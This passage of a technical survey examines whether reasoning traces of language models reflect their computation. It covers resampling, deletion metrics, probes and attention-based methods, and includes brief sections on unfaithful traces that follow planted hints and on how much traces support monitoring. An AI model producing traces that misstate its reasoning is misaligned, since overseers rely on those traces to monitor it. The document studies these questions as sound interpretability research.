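The GSM8K result does not show that the original traces had no effect. After the altered step, the model still had the question and any earlier steps, and it could write new working before answering. It could therefore ignore the error while still using the rest of the trace. Following an error does not always reveal a procedure either, because some of the insertions were confident statements of a wrong answer, which the model could copy. Jia and Mu make claims only about whether the trace affects the answer, not about whether it describes the computation.

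### Removing and resampling steps

A test of the whole trace can miss the fact that a few steps do most of the work. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure each step's effect by resampling. They stop the trace before a step, have the model finish it 50 times and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they do the same with the step included. The difference estimates the step's advantage:

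A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q is the same probability after the model adds step a. Thought Anchors, a related method, also resamples from points within a trace.

In one geometry solution, two steps mentioned a possible mistake. One suggested rechecking the problem setup and did not change the probability. The other questioned the coordinates of a point, which led the model to find a sign error, and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Both steps would count as verification or monitoring in most of the codebooks for step types.

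Du and colleagues then had language models judge from the text which steps mattered. Capable judges beat a baseline that used only how common important steps were, but remained well below the ceiling set by measurement noise, so a step's wording is only a partial guide to its effect. Training a model for the task helped a lot on traces with wrong answers and much less on traces with correct ones.

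However, a step's advantage does not measure whether the model needs that step. Suppose a model solves the marble puzzle 99% of the time, always by writing the same three deductions. Its chance of success is already 99% before the first deduction, because the resampled continuations contain those deductions too. Each deduction then has an advantage near zero, even if the model would fail without it.

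The same problem affects one of the paper's larger conclusions. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B had a high probability of success from the first step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. Du and colleagues describe these questions as "effectively solved before the response begins". The results show that the model could reliably reach the answer by writing more, but they don't show that it already had one.

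A cheaper method deletes one step at a time from a finished trace and measures how the probability of the answer changes. Angdembay and colleagues examined a score that averages these changes:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

T is the number of steps and a is the model's answer. If a trace has four steps, and deleting one reduces the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 while deleting any of the others has no effect, the score is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace.

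### Testing the tests

Angdembay and colleagues compared this score with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces from four models. A random faithful trace outscored a random unfaithful one only 34.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the score tended to rank unfaithful traces above faithful ones.

They offer a plausible explanation. A model that has really solved a problem can often work out a deleted step again, so deletion changes little. In a justification built around a particular answer, the steps may depend more on one another, so deletion does more damage. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for traces that people judged faithful and 0.405 for those they judged rationalisations.

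About 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, so checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces better than any metric that didn't use a judge model. A GPT-4o-mini judge that read the trace did better still, with an AUC of 0.782. Its AUC was 0.830 on correct answers but only 0.679 on wrong ones.

The judge's advantage may be less impressive than it looks, because the human annotators also judged from text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. If the labels partly measured plausibility, a judge that evaluates text the way people do would score well without detecting anything about the computation.

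Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva reduce this problem in their 2026 meta-evaluation by constructing cases with a known ground truth. Pan and Pan say the ground truth comes from correct answers that a model gave outright and from responses that followed a wrong hint. Angdembay and colleagues report that metrics that perturb the trace scored below chance on these cases too. This result is stronger evidence against the metrics because it does not depend on how convincing people find a trace. But knowing that a model followed a wrong hint doesn't tell us which of two legitimate procedures it uses when there is no hint.

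No metric of faithfulness is currently a gold standard, so *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) measures how much different metrics agree and does not claim to verify any of them.

The choice of traces can also bias a result, as when researchers keep only correct answers. Pan and Pan edited steps in arithmetic problems and checked whether the model's answer changed to the one that followed from the edit. They call this compliance. The effect of discarding wrong answers is:

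gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

A is 1 if the model complied with the edit, and C is 1 if it answered the original problem correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly and complies on 48 of those 60 and 24 of the other 40. Its compliance rate is 72% overall and 80% on the problems it answered correctly. The covariance of A and C is 0.48 − 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.048, and dividing by 0.60 gives the 8-point gap between the two rates.

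In their main experiment, with GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points. Jia and Mu studied only problems that the model had first answered correctly, so their rates may not apply to problems it first got wrong. A strategy study that labels only correct traces has the same limitation.

### Values before the trace states them

If a model computes an intermediate result before writing it down, the written step might be a report of earlier work. Researchers often use probes to look for such results. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows why probes can give both false positives and false negatives.

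He made ten copies of each word problem in a set, changing only the last digit of one number, so any difference in the model's later activations had to come from that digit. By comparing the copies' activations at the end of the prompt, he recovered the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models. An ordinary probe, which used one prompt at a time, was right 12–27% of the time, and chance was 10%. A probe's failure to find a value is therefore weak evidence that the value is absent from the activations.

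A successful probe is also ambiguous, because even an irrelevant number or colour word left information about itself at the end of the prompt. A probe that reads a sum there may be combining information about the two original numbers, even if the model never added them.

A value can also be present at a position where the model does not use it. Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences about the capital of a given city's country, without naming the country. From the twelfth layer onward, a probe could read the country at the last token at least 92% of the time. Yet replacing the model's entire state there with the state from another prompt did not change the answer. The model used the country at an earlier position, where replacing the directions that represented it did change the answer.

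Shalev Merin then examined two-step arithmetic problems where the model must find b before a. When the model answered directly, a probe read b at the end of the prompt up to 58% of the time. But replacing the state in every layer at all five positions between b's equation and the token before the answer produced the answer expected if b were stored in only 0.2–0.3% of cases. Replacing the state at one of the original numbers did so in 88–90%. These results are consistent with models computing the intermediate result only when they write it, though the experiment can't rule out a weak early version of the final answer. For the same problems with a written trace, he could not determine with this method whether the model had b in advance.

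When a short trace did state b, however, swapping the directions that represented b at the written digit changed the next result in 81% of cases. The model was therefore using the written value, regardless of what had happened before it wrote b.

### A scratchpad need not be a complete account

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that people conclude too much from failed hint tests. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, treats a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model remember things and plan. A trace can omit some influences and still contain enough information for a developer to monitor the model, and METR doubts that most safety analyses need full faithfulness.

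An unfaithful trace can still be useful. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down certain results, those results reveal something about its solution, even if a hint also influenced that solution. But the trace may show which results the model stored without showing how it got them. For example, someone who writes 36 + 59 = 95 in the margin has not recorded how they added the numbers.

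How much a trace reveals also varies between models. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview describes a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6, so findings from one model may not apply to its successor.

### When a label can describe the computation

Whether a trace can support a strategy label depends partly on whether the possible strategies write down different intermediate results. For example, there are two common ways to multiply 36 by 59. One rounds up and subtracts (36 × 60 = 2,160, and 2,160 − 36 = 2,124). The other splits the second number (36 × 50 = 1,800, 36 × 9 = 324, and the sum is 2,124). If a researcher changes 2,160 to 2,260 and the model answers 2,224, it has subtracted 36 from the written product. If this happens reliably, across many problems and without a hint, "rounds up and subtracts" is a reasonable claim about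 how the model uses its trace. The model might still be able to find 2,124 by another route when nobody alters the text.

The claim covers only the steps between written results, not how the model multiplied 36 by 60 or subtracted 36. The addition example is a reason not to rely on the model's own description of how it did those calculations.

The marble strategies are harder to tell apart because they pass through the same deductions, so changing a deduction affects the answer the same way under both. Until someone finds an internal difference that the two strategies predict, "supposition following" and "chain construction" are safer as descriptions of the text than of the computation, even when the model has been shown to depend on the text.

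## Measuring attention patterns during reasoning

If supposition following and chain construction differ inside a model, the difference may lie in which earlier lines the model draws on as it writes the next one. Attention weights record this, although researchers disagree about how much the weights explain.

There are far too many attention weights to examine directly. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 heads, whose traces averaged about 4,200 tokens. For a trace of that length, each head produces nearly 9 million attention weights, and the whole model produces about 17 billion.

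### Reducing the weights to a few features

Researchers usually choose some layers and heads, then average the attention weights between each pair of sentences. If a later sentence has 10 tokens and an earlier one has 20, the average covers 200 weights. This reduces the attention weights for a trace of 144 sentences to about 10,000 numbers per head.

The averaging can favour short sentences. Suppose every token in a later sentence gives 0.4 of its attention to a single token in an earlier sentence and none to the rest of that sentence. The average is 0.10 if the earlier sentence has 4 tokens but only 0.02 if it has 20. Summing the weights on the earlier sentence would give 0.4 in both cases but would favour long sentences whenever a head spreads its attention evenly over tokens.

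The next step is to summarise the weights, for example by distance. A token's mean attention distance is how many tokens back its attention falls on average. A token with 0.8 of its attention on the token just before it and 0.2 on one 100 places back has a mean distance of 20.8. A token with all its attention on one 21 places back has almost the same mean, so the mean can hide large differences between patterns.

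Entropy measures how widely attention spreads:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of attention on position j. Entropy is 0 if all the attention is on one position. It is 0.83 for shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and 1.10 for three equal shares. The maximum entropy rises with the number of positions, so a longer text can have higher entropy just because it is longer.

Kurtosis measures whether a few values stand far out from the rest:

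kurtosis = mean of (x − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (x − x̄)²]²

Suppose a trace has ten sentences, and x is the average attention each one receives from later sentences. If nine of them receive 0.02 and one receives 0.20, the mean x̄ is 0.038. The mean squared deviation is 0.002916, the mean fourth power of the deviations is about 0.000069, and the kurtosis is about 8.1. If five sentences receive 0.03 and five receive 0.05, every value is 0.01 from the mean and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

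Kurtosis doesn't depend on how large the outlier is. If the tenth sentence received 0.021 instead of 0.20, the kurtosis would still be 8.1. But it rises with the number of sentences, and one such outlier among 100 gives a kurtosis of 98. It is therefore reasonable to compare heads on the same traces, but comparing short traces with long ones could just measure their length.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues used kurtosis to find heads that concentrate on particular sentences. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that their model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they generated one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. GPT-4o labelled the sentences with eight step types, such as plan generation, fact retrieval and active computation.

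For each head, they calculated how much attention every sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They took the kurtosis of these values in each trace and averaged it across traces. They call heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads".

To check whether this is stable, they calculated each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.67, so heads that concentrate their attention in one half tend to do so in the other. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also mostly favoured the same sentences; pairs of them correlated at 0.60 on average. But pairs of randomly selected heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

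Sentences for planning, expressing uncertainty or checking earlier work received the most attention from receiver heads, while calculations received little. In a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same three types also received more attention than calculations and recalled facts. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the 14B reasoning model as in its base version, which suggested that training for reasoning had made the heads' attention more concentrated. The increase did not replicate in the Llama model, and the researchers call the conclusion tenuous.

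Differences between step types could come partly from their position in the trace. Attention weights sum to 1, so later sentences divide their attention among more earlier sentences, which lowers the scores of sentences late in a trace. The sentences that attend to late sentences are also close to them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason for these two effects to cancel out, though in exploratory analyses they found no evidence that position invalidated their results. Sentence length could matter too, because averaging over tokens can favour a short sentence like "Hmm, let's see", which has only a few tokens, over a line of arithmetic, which can have dozens.

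### Do the attended sentences matter?

Attention to a sentence doesn't show that the sentence affects anything, so Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with two other measures. For the first, counterfactual resampling, they sampled 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it. From the first set, they kept only those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, as measured by an embedding model. They compared the two sets' final answers using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For example, the divergence is 0.51 if half the continuations without the sentence are correct and half share one wrong answer, while 90% of those with it are correct and the rest share that wrong answer.

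In Du and colleagues' resampling, a necessary step can look unimportant because the model would write it again anyway. The filter for meaning only partly solves this problem. If the model nearly always writes the same deduction, few continuations pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

Planning and uncertainty had larger effects on the answer than calculations or recalled facts. In early answering, the test that Lanham and colleagues used, calculations ranked highest instead. The two results are compatible because a plan can determine which calculation the model does, while a model cut off before writing a calculation can't use its result.

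One trace shows how this relates to strategies. The model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of a correct answer rises sharply.

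This is a change of strategy in the strict sense, since counting digits could also give 19 if the model dropped the leading zero. Resampling identified the sentence where the change happened. But that sentence had the label "plan generation", the same as "Let me compute each term", so someone still had to read the text to find out what the new strategy was.

The other measure is attention suppression. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later token changed. This gives a table of direct links between sentences. In the same trace, the method linked the decimal value 419,430 to a later decision to check the conversion and to the sentence that confirmed the result. The method assumes that the model still works normally with a sentence blocked, although no sentences were blocked in training.

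The measures agree, but only modestly:

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

These correlations support the claim that, on average, sentences that receive more attention from receiver heads affect more of what follows. The relationship is fairly consistent, since it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces for resampling, but it is too weak for picking out individual sentences. If scores are normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.22 means that, of two randomly chosen sentences, the one with more attention has the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

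Higher correlations would be surprising, because noise in the resampling lowers them and the measures capture partly different things. Still, the measures disagree about a whole type of step, sentences that check earlier work. These sentences receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have relatively little effect on the final answer, so a classifier that used attention to measure importance would overrate them.

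Bogdan and colleagues also removed attention heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems, which the intact model answered correctly 64.1% of the time. Removing the 128 heads with the highest kurtosis made no significant difference. Removing the top 256 reduced accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 52.7% when they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers. With 512 heads removed, accuracy was 27.7% for the high-kurtosis heads and 37.3% for the others, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

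This is evidence that high-kurtosis heads as a group matter more for these problems than other heads. It is only weak evidence about the 16 heads that the findings on step types are based on, because they were among the 128 that the model apparently didn't need. It also doesn't show that the heads are connected to a strategy, since accuracy would fall even if the model followed the same strategy but made more mistakes.

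### The preplan-and-anchor rhythm

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* sorts heads by their mean attention distance over a response instead of by kurtosis. The researchers call the 30% of heads with the shortest distances local heads and the 30% with the longest global heads. They average the attention maps within each group and calculate two scores for every token.

Windowed Average Attention Distance uses the local heads and counts any distance above 10 as 10. A token with 0.8 of its attention on its neighbour and 0.2 on a token 100 places back would score 2.8 instead of 20.8. The score peaks where local heads attend further back than usual, which tends to happen at the start of a new phrase. Future Attention Influence uses the global heads and averages the attention a token receives from later tokens.

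According to the paper, the two scores show a recurring pattern. The model first draws on distant context to write an introductory "preplan" token. At the same point or just afterwards, it writes an "anchor" token that later text keeps drawing on. For example, in "So Aaron has 25 jewels", "So" might be the preplan token and "25" the anchor.

The main test used Qwen3-4B-Base's responses to 70 school mathematics problems. The researchers found that 52.5% of anchor peaks fell on or just after a preplan peak, compared with 36.9% expected by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40.2% and 30.0%. The tendency is real, but "rhythm" overstates it, since about half of the anchor peaks in Qwen and more than half in Llama did not follow the pattern.

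Anchor peaks from global heads coincided with 60.8% of those from receiver heads, compared with 22.4% by chance. Selecting heads by distance therefore leads to similar tokens to selecting them by kurtosis, perhaps partly because some heads belong to both groups.

The researchers also tested whether anchors affect later text. They replaced a token with one of the model's other likely choices, let the model continue, and compared the words in the new continuation with those in the original. The overlap was 0.534 when the replaced token had a high influence score and 0.631 when it had a low one. Replacing the high-scoring tokens caused the larger change in 87% of trials.

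The paper concludes that the score reflects something that "causally governs" planning, which is more than the experiment shows. Replacing a token tests the effect of that token, not of the attention it receives. Changing a digit in an intermediate result will change the later steps that use it, whereas swapping one filler word for another usually won't affect later steps. A better comparison would match tokens by type and position. Word overlap also can't distinguish a new strategy from a rewording, although the researchers describe some replacements that changed the model's approach.

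Training experiments provide stronger evidence that the scores are useful. Reinforcement learning usually gives every token in an answer equal credit for success or failure. The researchers gave 1.5 times as much credit to tokens they selected using the scores. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose from 52.6% with ordinary training to 63.1%, while giving the extra credit to random tokens raised it only to 55.0%. On five mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 39.4% to 43.2%, but fell to 32.5% when the extra credit went to the lowest-scoring tokens.

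It is less clear that the rhythm itself explains the improvement. Training worked best with attention maps from the middle third of the layers, where the link between preplan and anchor peaks was weakest. Tokens that later text draws on may be good targets for credit regardless of what comes before them. The researchers describe the rhythm as a regularity that helps assign credit, not as a complete theory of reasoning. The rhythm also would not distinguish the marble solutions, since both consist of phrases that introduce a result for the next line to use.

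### Entropy during a response

An average over a whole trace doesn't show when attention changes. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how attention entropy changes while a model writes. They averaged the weights over all heads in a layer before calculating entropy. If two heads each put all their attention on a different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their averaged weights have an entropy of 0.69. A high value can therefore mean that individual heads spread their attention widely or that different heads focus on different tokens.

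The study compared correct and incorrect responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to science, mathematics and logic questions. It recorded entropy in a lower, a middle and an upper layer at 101 evenly spaced points in each response. Average entropy barely distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones. However, entropy fluctuated more within incorrect responses, and this difference was significant in the lower and upper layers on all three benchmarks.

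These fluctuations may indicate hesitation, in which case they would measure a reasoning state rather than a strategy. They could also come from differences in response length. Sampling 101 points aligns short and long responses, but entropy can still vary more in a long response because the number of positions that attention can cover changes more.

Wang and colleagues also compared tasks before the model had written anything, by taking measurements at the last token of each question from 24 benchmarks. The share of near-zero values in a layer's output showed a clearer pattern across benchmarks in the lower layers than entropy did. But when they added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably (rank correlation with the original order was 0.37). Much of the apparent difference between tasks had therefore come from how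 the questions ended. They did not run this check on entropy, but entropy measured at the same token needs it just as much.

### What the answer draws on

*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) measures attention from the final answer back to the trace on quantitative problems. In one correct geometry solution, the first answer tokens attend to early steps, such as the fact that two angles are supplementary, and later tokens attend to later steps. The paper treats this forward movement as benign and associates disorganised patterns with uncertainty. It quantifies this distinction with a Self-Reading Quality score and uses examples with different scores to build steering vectors that promote the benign pattern.

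An answer that restates the solution in order would naturally draw on the trace in order, so forward movement through the trace may reflect how the model presents its answer more than how it reached that answer. Either marble solution would produce this pattern. Asking the model to give its conclusion before its reasons could test this explanation.

Attention at the answer can be misleading, as a counting task shows. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) presented letters one at a time and asked models which of two letters had appeared more often. Every occurrence should count equally, so the correct weighting is known exactly. They measured how much each position actually counted by regressing the model's final preference on the letters at all positions.

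The last few letters counted far more than the rest when the models answered directly, but every position counted almost equally when they wrote a reasoning trace first. In the four models whose attention the researchers recorded, the answer's attention to the original letters stayed concentrated on the beginning and end of the sequence, whether or not the models wrote a trace. Someone who measured only this attention would have concluded that the trace hardly changed how the models used the letters.

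In example traces that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went through the letters again in writing and then drew partly on the written counts for their answers, which may explain the improvement. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and note that they have not shown that the written counts caused the improvement.

### Choosing heads on separate data

For their letter-by-letter measurements, Xue and colleagues used only heads that responded selectively to the letters. They chose these heads using one set of conversations and measured attention in another. They used the same heads for direct answers and for answers after thinking, so the choice of heads could not cause a difference between the two.

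The separation matters because a model has so many heads that some will fit any pattern by luck. Suppose a researcher has five traces that follow suppositions and five that build chains, and calculates one attention score per trace for each of 1,920 heads. Even if the scores have nothing to do with strategy, there is a 2 in 252 chance that a given head's five scores for one strategy will all be higher than its five scores for the other. About 15 heads would therefore distinguish the two strategies perfectly on these ten traces but do no better than guessing on new ones.

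Bogdan and colleagues chose heads by kurtosis, without using the sentence labels, so their selection did not directly favour plans over calculations. The split-half correlation shows that heads with high kurtosis on some problems tend to have high kurtosis on others. For the Llama model, however, they reported results for 64 heads instead of 16 because the differences between step types were more pronounced with 64. The top types ranked the same either way, but the size of the differences is less convincing because they chose the number of heads using the same traces.

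### Importance of a sentence or choice of strategy

Most of these features describe tokens, sentences or heads, and few could tell the two marble solutions apart:

| Feature | What it describes | Could it separate the marble solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention distance | A head's range, or the start of a phrase | Unlikely, since both have similar phrases |
| Kurtosis | How unevenly a head spreads its attention | Not without knowing which sentences stand out |
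| Attention received from later text | The possible importance of a token or sentence | Unlikely, since both use the same deductions |
| Counterfactual resampling | The effect of a sentence on the answer | It could locate a choice of strategy but not name it |
| Changes in entropy | How steady attention is, perhaps a reasoning state | Unlikely |
| Order in which the answer draws on the trace | How the answer uses or restates the trace | Unlikely, since the order is the same |
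| Links between particular sentences | Which earlier lines a step uses | Possibly |

Links are the most promising because a supposition follower should draw on its previous deduction, while a chain builder should draw on a premise. Suppose that while writing the deduction about the red marble, the model gives 0.12 of its attention to the previous deduction and 0.03 to the premise about white and red in one trace, and the reverse in another. Of the attention given to these two statements, the previous deduction receives 80% in the first trace and 20% in the second, which is the kind of difference we would expect if the first trace followed a supposition and the second built a chain.

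The receiver-head score would not detect this difference. It leaves out attention between sentences fewer than four places apart, and in a marble solution the deductions are next to each other. It also averages over all later sentences, so it records how much attention a deduction receives but not which sentence the attention comes from.

The order of the links can also be informative. In one of the letter-counting traces, the model attended to the letters in sequence as it counted, then again as it rechecked. A model that tallied each target letter separately might also make two passes, while one that kept a running difference would need only one. The pattern would narrow down the possible procedures, but a reader would still need the text to distinguish a second tally from a check.

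Wording could produce the same difference in links. "If white then not red" resembles the premise about white and red more closely than "there is no red marble" does, so a head that matches similar words would give the premise more attention regardless of strategy. A fair test would need traces that follow different strategies in nearly the same words.

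## What attention weights leave out

Attention weights can also suggest the wrong strategy because they leave out the value vectors. Suppose that in a marble solution, a head gives a premise a weight of 0.9 and the previous deduction a weight of 0.1, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The premise's contribution then has a length of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the deduction's has a length of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The attention map would suggest chain construction, although the deduction's contribution is more than five times as long.

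### The rest of the computation

After the heads in a layer have moved information between positions, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention maps don't show this step. Much of a model's knowledge may lie in these networks. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) cites work by Kevin Meng and colleagues that located factual associations in GPT models mainly there rather than in the heads. In the marble puzzle, a head might bring "white" and "either white or red, but not both" together at one position, and the feed-forward network might then compute that there is no red marble. The attention pattern could look the same if the network computed the wrong result.

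Attention maps also label each position with its token, but earlier layers have already mixed information from other positions into the vector at that position. In an upper layer, attention to the word "red" may be attention to a vector that summarises half the puzzle.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) looked for relations between words, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", in attention maps. By the middle layers, the vector at a position was much less similar to its token's original vector. The maps still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, so a map's appearance is poor evidence of what the model is doing.

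The similarity result is less conclusive, because a vector can change direction and still identify its token. Abdelhalim and colleagues describe these attention results without numbers, and their example map comes from BERT, an older model that processes a whole text at once instead of generating one. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning traces than about the general practice of inferring relations from attention maps.

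Another complication is the attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite having little relevant content, usually the first token in the text. A common explanation is that a head's weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. Dangal and Shakya found a sink while measuring how attention declines with distance. In GPT-2, average attention fell from 0.0184 at a distance of 5 tokens to 0.0015 at 80, then jumped to 0.0156 at 100, where their sampling method often landed on the start of the text. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention was more than three times as high at 100 tokens as at 5.

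An attention sink can distort comparisons between traces. For example, a head might give the first token 0.85 of its attention in one trace and 0.60 in another, while giving a premise 0.03 and 0.08. The premise's raw weight more than doubles, but its share of the remaining attention is 20% in both traces. The raw weight describes how much the head copies from the premise, and the share describes how strongly it selects the premise among the tokens with content, so a study should specify which one it uses.

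Removing a head to test its importance can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the loss. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes a case in which two components do the same job. Removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one. In Bogdan and colleagues' experiment, removing 128 receiver heads made no significant difference. Those heads may have been unimportant, or other heads may have compensated.

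### Norms and rollout

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* proposes a correction for the first problem. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) replaces the weight α with the length of the vector that the position actually contributes:

‖α f(x)‖

f(x) is the vector at that position after the head's value and output transformations. Multiplying the attention weight by the length of f(x) gives 0.09 and 0.5 for the two marble statements, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, if the lengths in the example include both transformations. It also makes many sinks look less important. For example, a weight of 0.85 on a vector of length 0.02 contributes only 0.017.

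Length still leaves out direction. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet both would look important. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use. And because the measure covers only one layer, it doesn't show which earlier tokens supplied the information at a position.

Attention rollout traces information back through the layers. In each layer, it usually averages the heads' attention weights, then averages the result with a table in which every position attends only to itself. The second average accounts for the vector already at each position, to which the layer adds the heads' output. Multiplying the resulting tables from all layers gives the total weight of all paths from one position to another.

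For example, a model might have two layers. In the first layer, a deduction gives 0.8 of its attention to a premise and 0.2 to itself, while the conclusion attends only to itself. In the second, the conclusion gives 0.6 to the deduction and 0.4 to itself. After the averaging, the deduction's weight on the premise is 0.4 and the conclusion's weight on the deduction is 0.3. Rollout therefore gives the conclusion a weight of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on the premise, although the conclusion never attended to the premise directly.

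Rollout accounts for mixing, but in its basic form it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes that half of each vector comes from attention. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from one token to another. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a proof that these flows are Shapley values, a way of dividing credit fairly among contributors. However, a fair division of the flow helps explain the model's answer only if the flow reflects what affects that answer.

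### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both requirements mostly on LSTMs (networks that read words in sequence and update an internal state) with a single layer of attention on top.

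One study compared the attention an LSTM gave each word in movie reviews with the word's gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in that word. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, averaged 0.37, so the two measures put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before attention, tau was about 0.65, or roughly 83% of pairs. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the LSTM mixes information from different words.

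They then changed the weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling them at random often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", with the same prediction. Changing the weights did sometimes change the prediction, as when a model identified patients with diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words can be enough to identify the disease.

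In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker requirement, that attention should identify which inputs to the attention layer mattered. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classification changed, then did the same for a randomly chosen weight. On one dataset, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not in 8.7% of documents, and the reverse was true in 1.3%. Attention was therefore informative, but on all four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in at least 84% of documents.

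Serrano and Smith next removed inputs one at a time until the model's decision changed. Ordering the removals by gradient often changed the decision in fewer steps than ordering them by attention weight. In models that hadn't mixed information between words, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and ordering by attention worked about as well as ordering by gradient, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders.

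Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, but a model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. The fact that someone can insert different weights by hand doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests:

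- They forced the weights to be equal. On two news datasets, performance barely fell, so those tasks couldn't say much about attention either way.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without any adversary. For some diabetes cases it varied a lot, which made the alternative weights there less impressive.
- They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Such models existed, but their attention differed less from the original than the weights chosen text by text.
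- They gave the weights from each model to a simple classifier that processed every word in isolation, to see whether the weights helped it.

The last test produced these F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews (SST) | Long movie reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
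| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can help another classifier without having driven the original model's prediction, so this does not quite test faithfulness.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing and confirmed that adversarial models exist for some tasks. They defend attention as an explanation, though not the only one, and argue that a plausible explanation can be useful without being faithful. This defence is less helpful for strategy labels, because a label such as "chain construction" means that the model used one procedure and not another, and attention that fits both procedures doesn't support the label.

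### From small classifiers to generative transformers

The finding about mixing probably generalizes best, since a transformer with dozens of layers mixes information between positions many times. The distinction between a weight and its effect also applies to any model that multiplies weights by values.

Alternative attention weights may be harder to find for generative models than for classifiers. A two-class classifier reduces a whole review to one number, so many sets of weights can give the same result. A generative model assigns probabilities to thousands of possible tokens at every step, and alternative weights would have to reproduce them all. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method worked for classification but failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference tasks.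 However, a transformer also has far more heads to adjust, so its attention patterns may still not be unique.

Serrano and Smith's removal test needs changes too before it can be applied to transformer language models. They point out that almost anything might change the next word a language model predicts, often without affecting the meaning. They also tested only the final attention layer, in models without the multiple heads or self-attention of transformers.

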